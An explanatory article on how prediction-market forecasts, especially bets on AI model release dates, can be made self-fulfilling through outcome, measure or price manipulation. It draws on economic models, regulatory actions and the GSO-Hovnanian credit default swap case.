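# When Forecasts About AI Can Be Made Self-Fulfilling for Profit

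## What does it mean to make a forecast come true for profit?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, and they read the prices as probabilities. Some traders can influence the event, although the usual argument for trusting the prices assumes that they only know things about it. A forecast is self-fulfilling when making it, betting on it or believing it helps bring about what it predicts, and anyone who profits when the forecast comes true has a reason to help make that happen. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are a natural place to look for this because a handful of companies decide which models are released and when.

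Suppose an AI lab is preparing a new model, and a prediction market lists a contract on whether the lab will release it by Friday. The lab's release manager buys 10,000 "Yes" contracts at 40 cents each. On Wednesday the engineers ask for another week of testing. She talks them out of it, the model goes out on Thursday, and her $4,000 becomes $10,000.

### How a bet on a forecast works

Each bet of this kind is an event contract. It usually pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and for every holder of "Yes" someone else holds "No". When the release manager pays 40 cents for Yes, the person on the other side in effect pays 60 cents for No, and one of them gets the whole dollar. Some contracts instead pay an amount that varies with a measured result, as the law firm Dechert notes in *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*.

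Users, not a bookmaker, set the price by buying and selling, as the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026) explains. When Yes trades at 40 cents, a trader can expect to profit from buying Yes only if they think the chance of release is above 40%, and from buying No only if they think it is below. That is why people read the price as a probability, though how reliable this is depends on who is trading. This reading has good theoretical support when traders are well informed, risk-averse and limited in how much they can bet, according to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026).

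*Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a rule proposed by the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), puts 2025 trading volume on CFTC-registered prediction markets at more than $25 billion. Most of that money is on subjects other than AI. The Congressional Research Service found that sports made up about 87% of a year's trading on Kalshi, the largest regulated prediction exchange. The magazine Asterisk (2026) found dozens of markets on AI, with $25 million in volume on which lab would have the top model on a given date.

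Resolution is the ruling on whether the event happened. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, Kalshi names a source in each contract's terms and bases its ruling on that source's data. Its rival Polymarket also sets a source, an end date and rules for edge cases in advance, but it lets anyone propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750. Anyone may then dispute that answer within two hours. If a second proposal is also disputed, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the answer.

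What counts as a "release" depends on the contract's rules. The market explorer Struct reproduces the rules of a real contract on when OpenAI would release GPT-5. An open beta or a waiting list that anyone could join counted as a release, but a closed beta did not. Any product explicitly named GPT-5 would have counted, but one called GPT-4.5 would not.

A forecaster can also earn money without betting against anybody. Whoever wants the forecast pays for it directly, under a formula called a proper scoring rule. The best-known is the quadratic rule. If the forecaster reports probability p, and x stands for the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), the payment in dollars is

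S = 1 − (x − p)²

If the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, her expected payment is 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)². Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when p equals q. With a true belief of 60%, she expects 76 cents from reporting 60% and 67 cents from reporting 90%. She therefore expects to earn the most by reporting her true belief, provided she can't change q.

The release manager does not have to accept it. She can report 100% and ship the model, or report 0% and hold it back, and collect the full dollar either way. Whether she gains overall depends on what she loses by interfering, but the rule no longer guarantees that honest reporting is her best choice. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, name software releases, elections and sport as standard uses of prediction markets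 in which participants may have influence over the result. They add that this influence is sometimes what gives a trader better information than the public has.

### Four things that people confuse

The release manager engaged in outcome manipulation by acting to change the event so that she would win her bet. Buying No and then insisting on the extra week of testing would also have been outcome manipulation, and probably easier, since one objection can delay a launch. The term also covers tampering with the measure that settles the bet.

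Insider trading doesn't require any influence over the outcome. Suppose a designer at the lab sees the finished launch page on Wednesday, with Thursday's date on it, and buys Yes. The model would have come out on Thursday whether or not he traded. He has misused confidential information and taken money from the people who sold to him, but his trade has pushed the price closer to the truth. The Congressional Research Service reports that some people object to strict limits on insider trading in prediction markets because the limits could make prices less informative.

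In a criminal case from May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, used confidential company data to bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Fortune (2026) reported that the bets were on search trends. Prosecutors do not suggest in their announcement that he altered the trends themselves.

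When the bet is on a release date, it is harder to tell whether a trader knew the date or influenced it. In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, as Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The trades alone could reflect good guesses, a leaked date, or a trader who helped choose the date. The last seems far-fetched for such a small sum. Separately, Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* cites Wired's report that OpenAI fired an employee over bets on prediction markets. There too, the allegation is that the employee used confidential information.

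Price manipulation is trading to move the price, usually to influence people who see it. An investor who wants to sell shares in the lab might buy Yes until the price climbs from 40 to 80 cents, hoping for headlines about an imminent launch. He has no control over the launch date. If Friday passes without a release, he loses his stake, but he may not mind if the headlines helped him sell the shares at a better price.

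Researchers disagree about how well traders can manipulate prediction market prices. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reviews the older, more reassuring findings. In laboratory markets, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) found that other traders anticipated biased orders and discounted them. Rhode and Strumpf (2008) found that real attempts moved prices only briefly. In theory, a manipulator can even improve accuracy, because the money he is willing to lose attracts better-informed traders. But the newer model in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) predicts lasting effects where traders learn from the price, since a false price then changes what they believe. Another recent paper, *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulates one very rich, biased trader among others who partly follow the crowd, to examine when the distortion persists. The older results probably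 hold best in markets with many independent traders, and a contract on one lab's release date may not have many. The GPT-5 contract, for example, drew 359 traders.

Finally, a forecast can change events because people believe it, even if nobody is cheating. This is called performative prediction. Suppose honest traders respond to honest rumours and push the price to 80 cents. Customers and journalists now expect a model by Friday, and the lab's executives release it by then because a delay would look like a failure. The same price could have delayed the release if it had led a rival to rush out its own model first and the lab had decided to wait for a quieter week. A forecaster who wants to be right has to find a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is correct given the effects of publishing it.

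One person can do several of these at once. The release manager knew more than the public about the state of the model, so she was trading on inside information as well as manipulating the outcome. Exchanges still have reason to treat the two separately, because a rule against insiders alone would miss an outsider who can influence the outcome but has no inside information. Kalshi's *Source Agency Trading Prohibitions* separately bars people who hold material non-public information about a contract, people able to influence its outcome, and employees of the source that settles it.

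### Three routes to a self-fulfilling forecast

The simplest way to make a forecast come true is to influence the event directly, as the release manager did. Few people can do this, but some contracts depend on only a few people. In a 2026 advisory, CFTC staff asked exchanges to consider whether contracts that settle on the action of one person or a small group carry a heightened risk of manipulation, according to Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. The advisory's examples come from sport and include referees' decisions. A committee that picks a launch date has similar control over the outcome of a contract on that date.

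A trader can also manipulate the measure that settles the bet without changing the event itself. If the contract depends only on the new model's name, the lab could make Yes win by giving that name to a slightly altered old model. Outsiders can manipulate measures based on public behaviour. Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI use Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, so anybody who can influence enough votes can influence the bet. Asterisk objects that AI experts do not regard Arena as a credible measure. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* examines a similar weakness in contracts that settle on the price of an asset traded in a separate market. A trader can win such a contract by pushing the asset's price. In the paper's model, the manipulator takes money from ordinary traders in the prediction market, and the asset's price becomes a worse guide to its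 value.

The remaining route is to persuade others to act. A trader with no access to the lab might publish a confident forecast, push up the market price, or offer money to somebody on the release committee. Holders of credit default swaps, which pay out if a named borrower defaults, did this when they arranged defaults with the borrowers. The CFTC worries in its proposed rule that contracts on sensitive subjects could lead outsiders to pressure or bribe people with privileged access for information. Outsiders could also use pressure or bribes to get the decision they want. Publicity alone can also lead people to act, and the CFTC warns that attention to contracts on particular crimes could produce copycats.

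Price manipulation can also be performative prediction if the false price persuades people to make the event happen. If the investor's false price of 80 cents leads the lab to ship by Friday, the price turns out to have been a good forecast and he also wins his bet. This depends on people outside the market paying attention to the price. They increasingly do, at least for geopolitical risks. Asterisk finds that mainstream media cite Polymarket more and more, so its prices reach professionals who may never visit the site.

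### Who has a stake in AI forecasts

A forecaster can profit from a forecast without betting on it. A lab that tells investors its revenue will triple has made a forecast, and it gains if the forecast comes true, even though no exchange lists a contract on it.

| Who | What they gain if the forecast comes true | What they can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Labs | Sales, reputation, easier fundraising | Release dates, product names, which model goes on a leaderboard |
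| Staff | Value of their shares, bonuses, winnings if they bet | Their own part of the schedule or of a test |
| Investors | A higher price for what they own | Capital, and pressure on management |
| Funders, such as foundations and governments | Seldom cash; influence, and a record of having backed the right thing | Grants and contracts that pay for the predicted work |
| Outside traders | The payout on their contracts | Public votes, publicity, offers to insiders |

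The GPT-5 contract had a total volume of about $130,000, which is trivial for a company like OpenAI. No lab would move a major launch to win that bet, because its sales and share price matter far more. But winnings of $6,000 or $60,000 could matter a good deal to an employee who would bear little of the harm from a botched release.

### Productive and empty fulfilment

A forecast can be self-fulfilling without being fraudulent. A company that announces a target, hires people to reach it and then reaches it has made its forecast come true, and its customers have something new. The same goes for an investor who predicts that a lab will grow and funds the growth. This can be called productive fulfilment, because the forecast comes true when the thing it was meant to track really happens.

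Fulfilment is empty when the measure moves and nothing real has changed. Examples are the renamed old model and a leaderboard position won with organised votes. The GPT-5 contract left some room for this because it counted an open waiting list as a release. A lab could in principle have met the terms while most people who signed up still had no model to use, and holders of Yes would have received the same dollar as for a full launch.

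Many cases fall in between. When the release manager overruled her engineers, the public did get a new model on Thursday, so the fulfilment was not empty. But the model was less tested than it would have been a week later, and the extra testing may have been worth more to the public than the early date. A deliberate delay to win a No bet is a different kind of in-between case, because the model does stay unreleased, as forecast, but customers are worse off for the wait.

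## When does it pay to change an outcome you have bet on?

Changing an outcome pays when the extra winnings are larger than the cost of the change. Suppose a prediction market lists a contract on whether an AI lab will release a model by the end of June. An engineer on the release team is thinking of buying Yes and then hurrying the launch along. Her decision depends on five quantities:

- N, the number of contracts she buys
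- p, the average price she pays for each
- q, the chance of a June release if she does not interfere
- d, the amount by which her interference raises that chance
- c, the cost of interfering, which includes any penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it

Each contract pays $1 with probability q + d, and she paid p for it. Her expected profit is therefore N(q + d − p) − c, and the plan pays if

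N(q + d − p) > c

Suppose she buys 200,000 contracts at an average of 25 cents each, for a total of $50,000. The release has a 20% chance without her, and she can raise that to 70% by cutting short a round of testing. She thinks the lab has a 10% chance of finding out, which would cost her $400,000 in pay and fines, so her expected cost is $40,000. On average, the contracts bring in 200,000 × (0.20 + 0.50 − 0.25) = $90,000 more than she paid for them, so she expects to gain $50,000 after that cost. If she made the same bet and left the launch alone, she would lose $10,000 on average, because she would be paying 25 cents each for contracts worth 20 cents.

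Even if she carries out the plan, there is a 30% chance that the release slips and she loses her whole stake, so a cautious person would want an expected profit well above zero.

The calculation changes if she bought the contracts months ago with no thought of interfering. She can't get the purchase price back whatever she does, so she only has to compare her winnings with and without interference. For someone who already holds the contracts, interfering pays if

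Nd > c

Here Nd is $100,000, so she gains $60,000 by interfering. The gain is the same whether she paid 25 cents or 65. An honest bettor can therefore acquire a motive to interfere later, for example when her employer moves her onto the release team.

Both conditions apply in the same way to someone who bets on No and delays the launch. In that case, d is the amount by which she lowers the chance of release.

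### Liquidity, secrecy and the odds

The engineer needs other people to sell her 200,000 contracts at about 25 cents. A market is liquid if traders can buy or sell a lot without moving the price much, and many prediction markets are not. If her own buying drives the average price up to 50 cents, she pays $100,000 for contracts that will be worth $140,000 after she interferes. The difference only covers her $40,000 cost, so she gains nothing. Buying fewer contracts barely helps. If the price starts at 20 cents and climbs in a straight line as she buys, she does best by buying about 167,000 contracts, for an expected gain of less than $2,000.

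A thin market therefore gives an outcome some protection, because nobody can win much by changing it. A $50,000 order in the small GPT-5 contract, for example, would have been hard to fill without attracting notice. But markets with more trading tend to be more accurate, as Robin Hanson, an economist and pioneer of prediction markets, observes in his chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006). Attracting more money to a question may improve the forecast, but it may also give traders more to gain by changing the outcome.

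Other traders will also charge more if they suspect that someone plans to interfere. If they think the chance of interference is m, a fair price for Yes is q + md. When m is 10%, the price is 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.50, or 25 cents, which is what the engineer paid. When m is 60%, the price is 50 cents, and she no longer gains anything. If the other traders were certain of her plan, they would charge 70 cents and she would lose her $40,000. Someone who buys in order to interfere can therefore profit only while other traders underestimate the chance of interference, and a large, well-timed order may be enough to alert them. Someone who already holds the contracts has less need to hide her plan from other traders, because a higher price doesn't reduce Nd, but she still has to hide it from her employer and the authorities.

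The starting odds matter too. Suppose a weekend of overtime by the testing team would triple the odds of release, whatever they were before, and the market price equals the chance of release without the overtime.

| Chance before | Chance after | Gain per contract | Gain per dollar staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 15 cents | $1.50 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 cents | 50 cents |
| 90% | 96% | 6 cents | 7 cents |

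These gains are before subtracting the cost of the overtime. The close contest offers the largest gain per contract, so it is the most tempting for a trader who already holds a fixed number of contracts or faces a cap on how many she may hold. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* finds that suspicious last-second trading in the Bitcoin contracts it examines is heaviest when the bet is close to even.

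An unlikely event offers the most profit per dollar, because its contracts are cheap. A trader with little cash would therefore look for long shots, provided that enough people were willing to sell. So would a trader with complete control over the outcome, because she can make any event nearly certain, and the probability rises most when it starts low. But long shots tend to be overpriced. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) cites a study of more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts in which low-priced contracts won less often than their prices implied. A big bet on something nobody expected also looks suspicious once it happens.

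### Forecasters who earn a score

A forecaster paid by score holds no contracts, but she can have a similar motive, because proper scoring rules assume that she can't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of that assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

Take the logarithmic rule, under which the forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she reports 90%, she scores ln 0.9 = −0.105 when the event happens and ln 0.1 = −2.303 when it doesn't. (Scores are never above zero, so a client would add a fixed fee.) For an event with a 50% chance, she does best to report 50%, and she scores −0.693 either way. Now suppose that she can first push the chance up to 90% and then report 90%. Her expected score becomes

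0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325

Interfering raises the forecaster's expected score by 0.368 points. If the client pays her $100,000 per point, she profits from interfering as long as it costs less than about $36,800. Under the quadratic rule, the same interference raises her expected payment from 75 cents to 91 cents.

Her report is honest in both cases, so a client who checked only for honesty would find nothing wrong. She would do just as well by pushing the chance down to 10% and reporting that. A trader holding Yes wants the event to happen, whereas a forecaster who can still revise her report only wants it to be predictable. Once her report is final, her motive depends on the number she gave. If it was 50%, she scores −0.693 whatever happens and has no reason to interfere. If it was 90%, she scores 2.197 points more if the event happens than if it doesn't, so her incentive is much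 like that of a trader holding Yes. Some researchers have looked for payment rules that remove incentives for harmful actions. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) calls such rules "principal-aligned".

### Optimists and pessimists on the same project

The engineer was the only person interfering with the launch, but in a company that runs its own prediction market, many of the people who bet on a project may also be working on it. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) modelled this situation in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, which they believed was the first formal analysis of outcome manipulation in prediction markets.

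In the model, employees trade contracts on whether a project will finish by its deadline. Each has some private information, and the market price reveals all of it to everyone. They still disagree because they started with different opinions. Each employee can also help or hinder the project. An effort of size m adds m to the logarithm of the odds of success if the employee is helping and subtracts m if the employee is hindering. Each extra bit of effort costs more than the last.

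Employees who are more optimistic than the market buy Yes and help the project. Pessimists buy No and hinder it. Nobody needs to have wanted the project to fail before the market opened, since it is the bet that creates the motive. Trader i keeps adding effort until the cost of a little more equals

(πᵢ − p) / Aᵢ

where πᵢ is her own estimate of the chance of success, p is the market price and Aᵢ measures how much she dislikes risk. If her estimate matches the price, she takes no net position and leaves the project alone. A negative value means that she hinders.

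These efforts partly cancel out. An optimist might stay late to finish a component while a pessimist raises needless objections at a review. Both have spent effort, but the project may end up roughly where it would have been anyway. Ottaviani and Sørensen count the offsetting part of the effort as a social waste.

Opposing traders' efforts don't usually cancel completely. If two traders are equally averse to risk, the net push is zero only when the price is 50 cents. Otherwise the trader whose estimate is nearer 50% pushes harder, because the same effort moves her estimate further, just as overtime did most in the close contest. Suppose the optimist puts the chance of success at 40% and the pessimist puts it at 10%. The price in the model is then about 21 cents, which is 19 cents below the optimist's estimate and 11 cents above the pessimist's, so the optimist works harder and the net effect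 helps the project. If their estimates are 90% and 60% instead, the pessimist is nearer 50% and the net effect hurts the project.

In the two-trader case, the market pulls the project's chance of success towards 50%. It slightly helps projects that look likely to fail and slightly harms those that look likely to succeed, which is a drawback for a manager who wants to check whether a healthy project is on schedule. The pull never carries the price past 50 cents. A forecaster who earns a score and can still revise her report has the opposite influence, since she gains by making the result more certain.

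These results rest on strong assumptions. The traders are perfectly competitive, meaning that each takes the price as given and ignores the effect of her own orders on it. Ottaviani and Sørensen concede that this is "perhaps unrealistic" but adopt it to separate outcome manipulation from price manipulation. The assumption is especially doubtful in an office market with twenty participants. The traders also have constant absolute risk aversion, which means that someone's willingness to gamble $100 does not depend on how rich she is. Under this assumption, the size of each bet depends on how far the trader's initial opinion lies from the market's, and manipulation doesn't change that size. Readers can then treat the price as a probability that already includes the effect of everyone's manipulation. Under other attitudes to risk, Ottaviani and Sørensen expect manipulation to distort the price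 as well. They leave measuring these effects in real markets to future work.

### When the people who decide the outcome also bet

Ottaviani and Sørensen's traders work against each other because they disagree. Chakraborty and Das showed in *Trading On A Rigged Game* (2016) that people who decide an outcome can also end up working together without communicating.

The model has two players, Alice and Bob, who could be students betting on the rating of a course. Each has a private impression of the course, good (1) or bad (0). Alice bets first, then Bob may bet, and afterwards they both vote 0 or 1. The contract pays the average of the two votes, so it is worth nothing, 50 cents or $1. Alice knows only the probability that Bob will bet. If he doesn't bet, he votes honestly. If he bets, he votes for whatever earns him the most, and so does she. The set-up resembles an earlier experiment in which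 students traded on the ratings that students gave their instructors.

Alice and Bob trade with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, starting at 50 cents. It uses a scoring rule to pay each trader the score of the price she leaves minus the score of the price she found, so she makes money by moving the price closer to the final result.

Suppose Alice raises the price above 50 cents. Her best vote is now 1, whatever Bob does, so Bob can infer her vote from her trade and choose the result with his own. He can vote 1, making the contract worth $1, and move the price up to $1, or vote 0, making it worth 50 cents, and move the price down to 50 cents. Whatever his impression of the course, under the logarithmic rule he earns more by voting 1 if Alice left the price below 80 cents, and more by voting 0 if she left it above. At exactly 80 cents, he earns the same either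 way.

Alice can work this out in advance. If she thinks Bob is likely enough to bet, she moves the price to 80 cents and stops, leaving him just enough profit to make agreeing with her worthwhile. Bob then moves the price the rest of the way and votes with her. If she thinks his impression of the course was probably bad, she moves the price to 20 cents instead, and they both vote 0. Together they win the most that the market maker can lose, and Alice gets about 68% of it. Chakraborty and Das call this a collusive equilibrium, where "equilibrium" means that neither player can gain by changing only their own choices.

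When Bob bets, the final price in a collusive equilibrium is exactly right, since the market predicts a top rating and the course gets one. But you can learn almost nothing from the price about whether the course was good. A good forecasting record is therefore poor evidence that nobody is manipulating the outcomes.

If Bob probably won't bet, Alice can't rely on him to go along with her, so she sets the price at the average vote she actually expects, including her own planned vote. In this informative equilibrium, an observer can infer Alice's private impression of the course from the price, as long as her impression helps predict Bob's. She may still vote against her own impression, because she tends to guess Bob's vote and match it.

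Of the two equilibria, the informative one requires the probability that Bob stays out to exceed a threshold between roughly 80% and 100%. The threshold depends on the scoring rule and on how sure Alice is about Bob's impression of the course. Under the quadratic rule, if Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob liked the course, the threshold is about 95%, so a chance of about 5% that he will bet is enough to make her give up honest forecasting.

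In the model, a market is well inside the collusive range when most of the people who decide an event also bet on it. A company market on a launch date comes close to this if the whole launch team trades. A national election does not, because no single voter has much effect on the result. Markets that settle by vote are also exposed. Chakraborty and Das point to Augur, a prediction platform whose "reporters" vote on what happened and can bet on the same question. Disputed Polymarket contracts, which UMA holders settle by vote, carry the same risk if the voters hold positions.

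The model probably overstates the risk for most real markets, because in it two people completely control the result and the market maker must keep trading however suspicious the orders look. Where traders bet against each other, the others could refuse to sell. Chakraborty and Das also sketch a version with extra voters who never bet. Both types of equilibrium still exist in that version, but Alice and Bob can no longer fix the result together, and Bob's own impression starts to affect what he does.

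### Is sabotage rare?

Hanson has argued for twenty years that people who have a reason to change an outcome they have bet on seldom do so, at least when it means causing serious harm. The issue became prominent in July 2003, when the Pentagon's research agency cancelled the Policy Analysis Market, a planned market on events in the Middle East, within days of press reports about it. Critics had objected that terrorists could bet on an attack and then carry it out.

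Hanson's evidence comes mainly from stock markets, where a saboteur could bet against a company's shares and then damage the company. In his 2006 chapter he reports that a thorough study of trading before the attacks of September 11, 2001 found nothing suspicious, and that nobody ever linked trades to the 1982 Tylenol poisonings. The closest case he could find was Roger Duronio, an employee of the brokerage firm PaineWebber. In 2002 Duronio invested $20,000 in options that would pay if the share price fell, then set off a malicious program on a thousand of the company's computers. He caused $3 million of damage, but the share price held and investigators soon caught him. Hanson's later blog post *Market Sabotage is Rare* adds a 2010 case in which someone bet against a European company's shares and then poisoned its chief executive. The executive survived and the poisoner did not get away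 with it. The nearest Hanson found to a success was hackers selling a firm's shares and then attacking it with ransomware or stealing its data.

He attributes the rarity mostly to the need for secrecy. Few people have both much capital and the position or knowledge needed to do damage. Share prices also move for many other reasons, so an investor would need a series of attacks to be reasonably sure of a profit, and each new saboteur he approached might report him. In terms of the profit condition, d is small and c is large. Prediction markets usually involve far less money than stock markets, so N is small as well.

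Hanson makes an exception for events that individuals can easily influence, such as whether a company's project will meet its deadline. Whether an employee betting on that market is tempted to delay the project depends on everything she has at stake. Suppose finishing on time is worth $200 to her in professional reputation. If she pays $50 for a contract that pays $100 if the project is late, she is still $100 better off if it finishes on time than if it is late. If the contract paid $300 instead, she would be better off if the project were late.

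The law professors Macey and Enriques focus on such events. They argue that the narrower the contract, the easier it is for one person to control the result. A baseball pitcher gives up almost nothing by throwing a ball instead of a strike, and nobody can tell a deliberate ball from an ordinary one. When c is that low, even a small market offers plenty of motive. They consider contracts on who will win the game much safer, partly because a cheater can't know whether somebody else is cheating for the other side.

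The former congressman George Santos traded a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address. According to a CFTC order that Macey and Enriques cite, he also tried to move the price by posting misleading statements about his plans. That is price manipulation, and the CFTC's finding did not depend on whether he changed his plans to win, but he had full control over the outcome. He gave up $17,570, paid a $17,500 penalty and accepted a three-year trading ban. If the $17,570 was his whole profit, the scheme was worth trying for anyone who put the chance of getting caught below about one half and didn't mind the ban or the embarrassment. The case supports Hanson on detection, since Santos was conspicuous and the regulator caught him. It also shows that a small stake can be enough to tempt someone.

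Life insurance is an older precedent for worrying about the contract itself. Hanson acknowledges that people have bought insurance on the lives of people they planned to murder, which he takes as proof that sabotage can pay when one person has a large enough stake in something he can influence directly. Macey and Enriques note that since 1774 British law has refused to recognise policies taken out by people with no real interest in the life insured. When a man dies, a widow who depended on his income suffers a loss that a stranger who insured him does not, and that loss is part of her c.

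Another reason for calm is that other traders may price manipulation in. The dealers in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* discount late trades they suspect, which leads the manipulator to hold back some of the time. As the engineer's example showed, enough suspicion can wipe out the profit of someone who buys in order to interfere, but it does much less to restrain people who already hold contracts. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, every trader knows about the manipulation and the price fully reflects it, yet traders still manipulate because each compares Nd with c for the contracts she has. Suspicion also makes the price a less accurate forecast. If traders think there is a 10% chance of interference in the June release, the price is 25 cents, while the real chance is 20% without interference and 70% with it.

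Hanson accepts in the Cato Podcast's 2026 episode *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson* that any reward for having information about the world is also a reward for changing the world. He adds that journalists and academics face the same temptation, though it may be stronger in prediction markets because those markets are better at turning money into effort.

The historical record is good evidence about crimes that attract an investigation, but much weaker evidence about a slow code review or an unnecessary round of tests. An employee can usually defend these as ordinary caution, and nobody would think to connect them with a bet. Hanson's point about secrecy applies only when the person with the money and the person who controls the outcome have to find each other secretly. Most of that difficulty disappears if an investor can lawfully approach whoever controls the outcome and offer to pay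 for the result he wants.

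## What happened when credit default swap traders arranged defaults?

Traders in credit default swaps have made offers of this kind to borrowers, with lawyers drafting the terms. A credit default swap (CDS) is a contract in which the protection buyer pays a regular fee and the protection seller pays out if a named borrower defaults. Lenders buy CDS to insure their loans, but someone who has lent nothing can buy one as a bet. The borrower is not a party to the contract.

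### How a swap pays out

After a default, the seller owes the buyer

notional × (1 − recovery price)

The notional is the amount of debt the contract covers. The recovery price is what the borrower's debt is worth after the default, per dollar of face value. Suppose a bank holds $10 million of a company's bonds and has bought protection on all of them. If the company defaults and the bonds fall to 40 cents on the dollar, the seller pays the bank $6 million. The bonds are still worth $4 million, so the bank has lost only the fees it paid for the protection.

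CDS traders use standard terms written by their trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA). The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2018) explains how these terms worked at the time. In North America, a borrower had defaulted if it failed to pay $1 million or more when due, after any grace period. A committee of ten dealers and five investment firms decided whether a borrower had defaulted. If so, it held an auction to set the recovery price, usually based on the borrower's cheapest qualifying bond.

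Sellers set their fees on the assumption that companies avoid default whenever they can, to protect their reputation and their access to credit. Robert Pickel, a former chief executive of ISDA, testified to this, and the court accepted it. The assumption is reasonable for an ordinary default, which does a company a lot of harm. It is much weaker for a missed payment that is just large enough to trigger the swaps but too small for other lenders to act on. Missing that payment does the company little harm, so a trader with a large CDS position can afford to offer the company enough to miss it.

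### From Codere to Hovnanian

In 2013 GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, held credit default swaps (CDS) on the Spanish gambling company Codere. GSO offered Codere a loan if it would pay some interest late, and Codere paid late. *Dark Knights* (Danis and Gamba, 2020) lists the deal among cases in which CDS investors intervened in a company's affairs. Codere was in such poor shape that it would probably have defaulted soon anyway, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CDS Market Integrity After Hovnanian* (2018). But a CDS covers a fixed period, so the date of a default can determine which side profits.

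In December 2016 the radio company iHeart deliberately missed a payment on a bond held by its own subsidiary. The missed payment triggered iHeart's CDS without depriving any outside lender of money. Ryan Mollett, a senior manager at GSO, saw that he could combine the two ideas, and by February 2017 he was considering the American homebuilder Hovnanian.

Hovnanian needed to replace debt due in 2019. Its agreements with earlier lenders barred it from using its cash to repay most of that debt, and it had found few new lenders. GSO bought protection on about $333 million of Hovnanian's debt, and the two companies announced a refinancing on December 28, 2017. GSO would lend Hovnanian $132.5 million at 5% interest, well below the market rate, and swap some of its old notes for cash and new notes. In return, a Hovnanian subsidiary would buy $26 million of the old 8% notes, and Hovnanian would skip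 the interest payment due to that subsidiary on May 1, 2018.

Half a year's interest at 8% on $26 million is $1.04 million, so the missed payment would just exceed the $1 million threshold but be far too small to let Hovnanian's other lenders demand their money back. Hovnanian had the cash to pay, and would only be failing to move money from one part of the group to another. This was an attempt at empty fulfilment, a default on paper with no loss to any outside lender.

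A default alone would not have earned GSO much, because most of Hovnanian's debt was trading near face value. The refinancing therefore included new notes that paid only 5% and were not due until 2040. Investors would value such notes well below face value, and the notes' price would become the recovery price. Hovnanian paired them with new 13.5% notes, which were worth more than face value, so that the package would still attract bondholders.

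| Recovery price, per $100 of face value | Payout on $333 million of protection |
|---|---|
| 100 | Nothing |
| 82 | $60 million |
| 50 | $167 million |
| 32 | $226 million |

K&L Gates' *By Indirections Find Directions Out* (2018) reports that some observers expected the new notes to trade at about 50. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Unconventional CDS Credit Events* (2018), the notes were trading at about 32 on March 26, 2018, while the next cheapest Hovnanian debt was at about 82. At those prices, the new notes would have added about $166 million to GSO's payout.

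GSO shared some of its expected winnings with Hovnanian through the low interest rates, so in effect the protection sellers would have paid for part of the company's refinancing. The plan made sense for GSO if the payout was worth more than the interest it gave up. Accounts differ on when GSO decided to interfere. The court found that GSO had bought its CDS in anticipation of the deal. K&L Gates, relying on public information, writes that GSO bought them in early 2017 because it expected a genuine default, and that the swaps lost their value when Hovnanian refinanced. If so, GSO was like the bettor who places an honest bet and only later acquires a motive to interfere.

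One of the sellers was the hedge fund Solus. From November 2016 it judged a default less likely than the market did, and it went on to sell protection on $260.5 million of Hovnanian's debt. In a default with a recovery price of 50 cents on the dollar, Solus would have owed about $130 million, even though it may have been right about Hovnanian's finances.

Solus first tried to outbid GSO by offering Hovnanian a loan at below-market rates. The loan had a clause that put Hovnanian in default to Solus if any missed payment triggered the CDS. Both sides of the bet were now offering Hovnanian money, GSO to default and Solus not to. Hovnanian chose GSO, which offered long-term loans at lower rates.

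Solus sued on January 11, 2018, alleging that GSO had manipulated the market and bribed Hovnanian to escape "massive" losses, according to Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Solus Sues GSO, Hovnanian Over CDS 'Manipulation'* (2018). On January 29, Judge Laura Taylor Swain refused to block the deal, without ruling on whether it was manipulation. She held that money could compensate Solus if it won later, and that ISDA could change its own terms if such deals threatened the market. She did not resolve the disagreement between Pickel, who had warned of an "existential threat" to CDS, and GSO's expert.

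The refinancing went through on February 1, but opposition grew. On April 24, CFTC staff warned in the *Statement on Manufactured Credit Events* (2018) that such defaults "may constitute market manipulation". The financial news service IFR explained at the time that the CFTC regulates CDS on indices, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates CDS on single companies. The CFTC had an interest in the case because Hovnanian was one of 100 companies in a widely traded index. The CFTC's chairman nevertheless told Bloomberg that he would prefer ISDA and the traders to solve the problem themselves, according to *Citadel Securities's Swaps Chief Frets Over Engineered CDS Deals* (2018).

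In the same article, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Citadel's hedge fund was involved in Hovnanian CDS trades. K&L Gates lists Citadel among the investment firms on the committee that would have ruled on the default. CDS therefore share a weakness with Polymarket's disputed contracts, because the people who settle a bet may have money on it.

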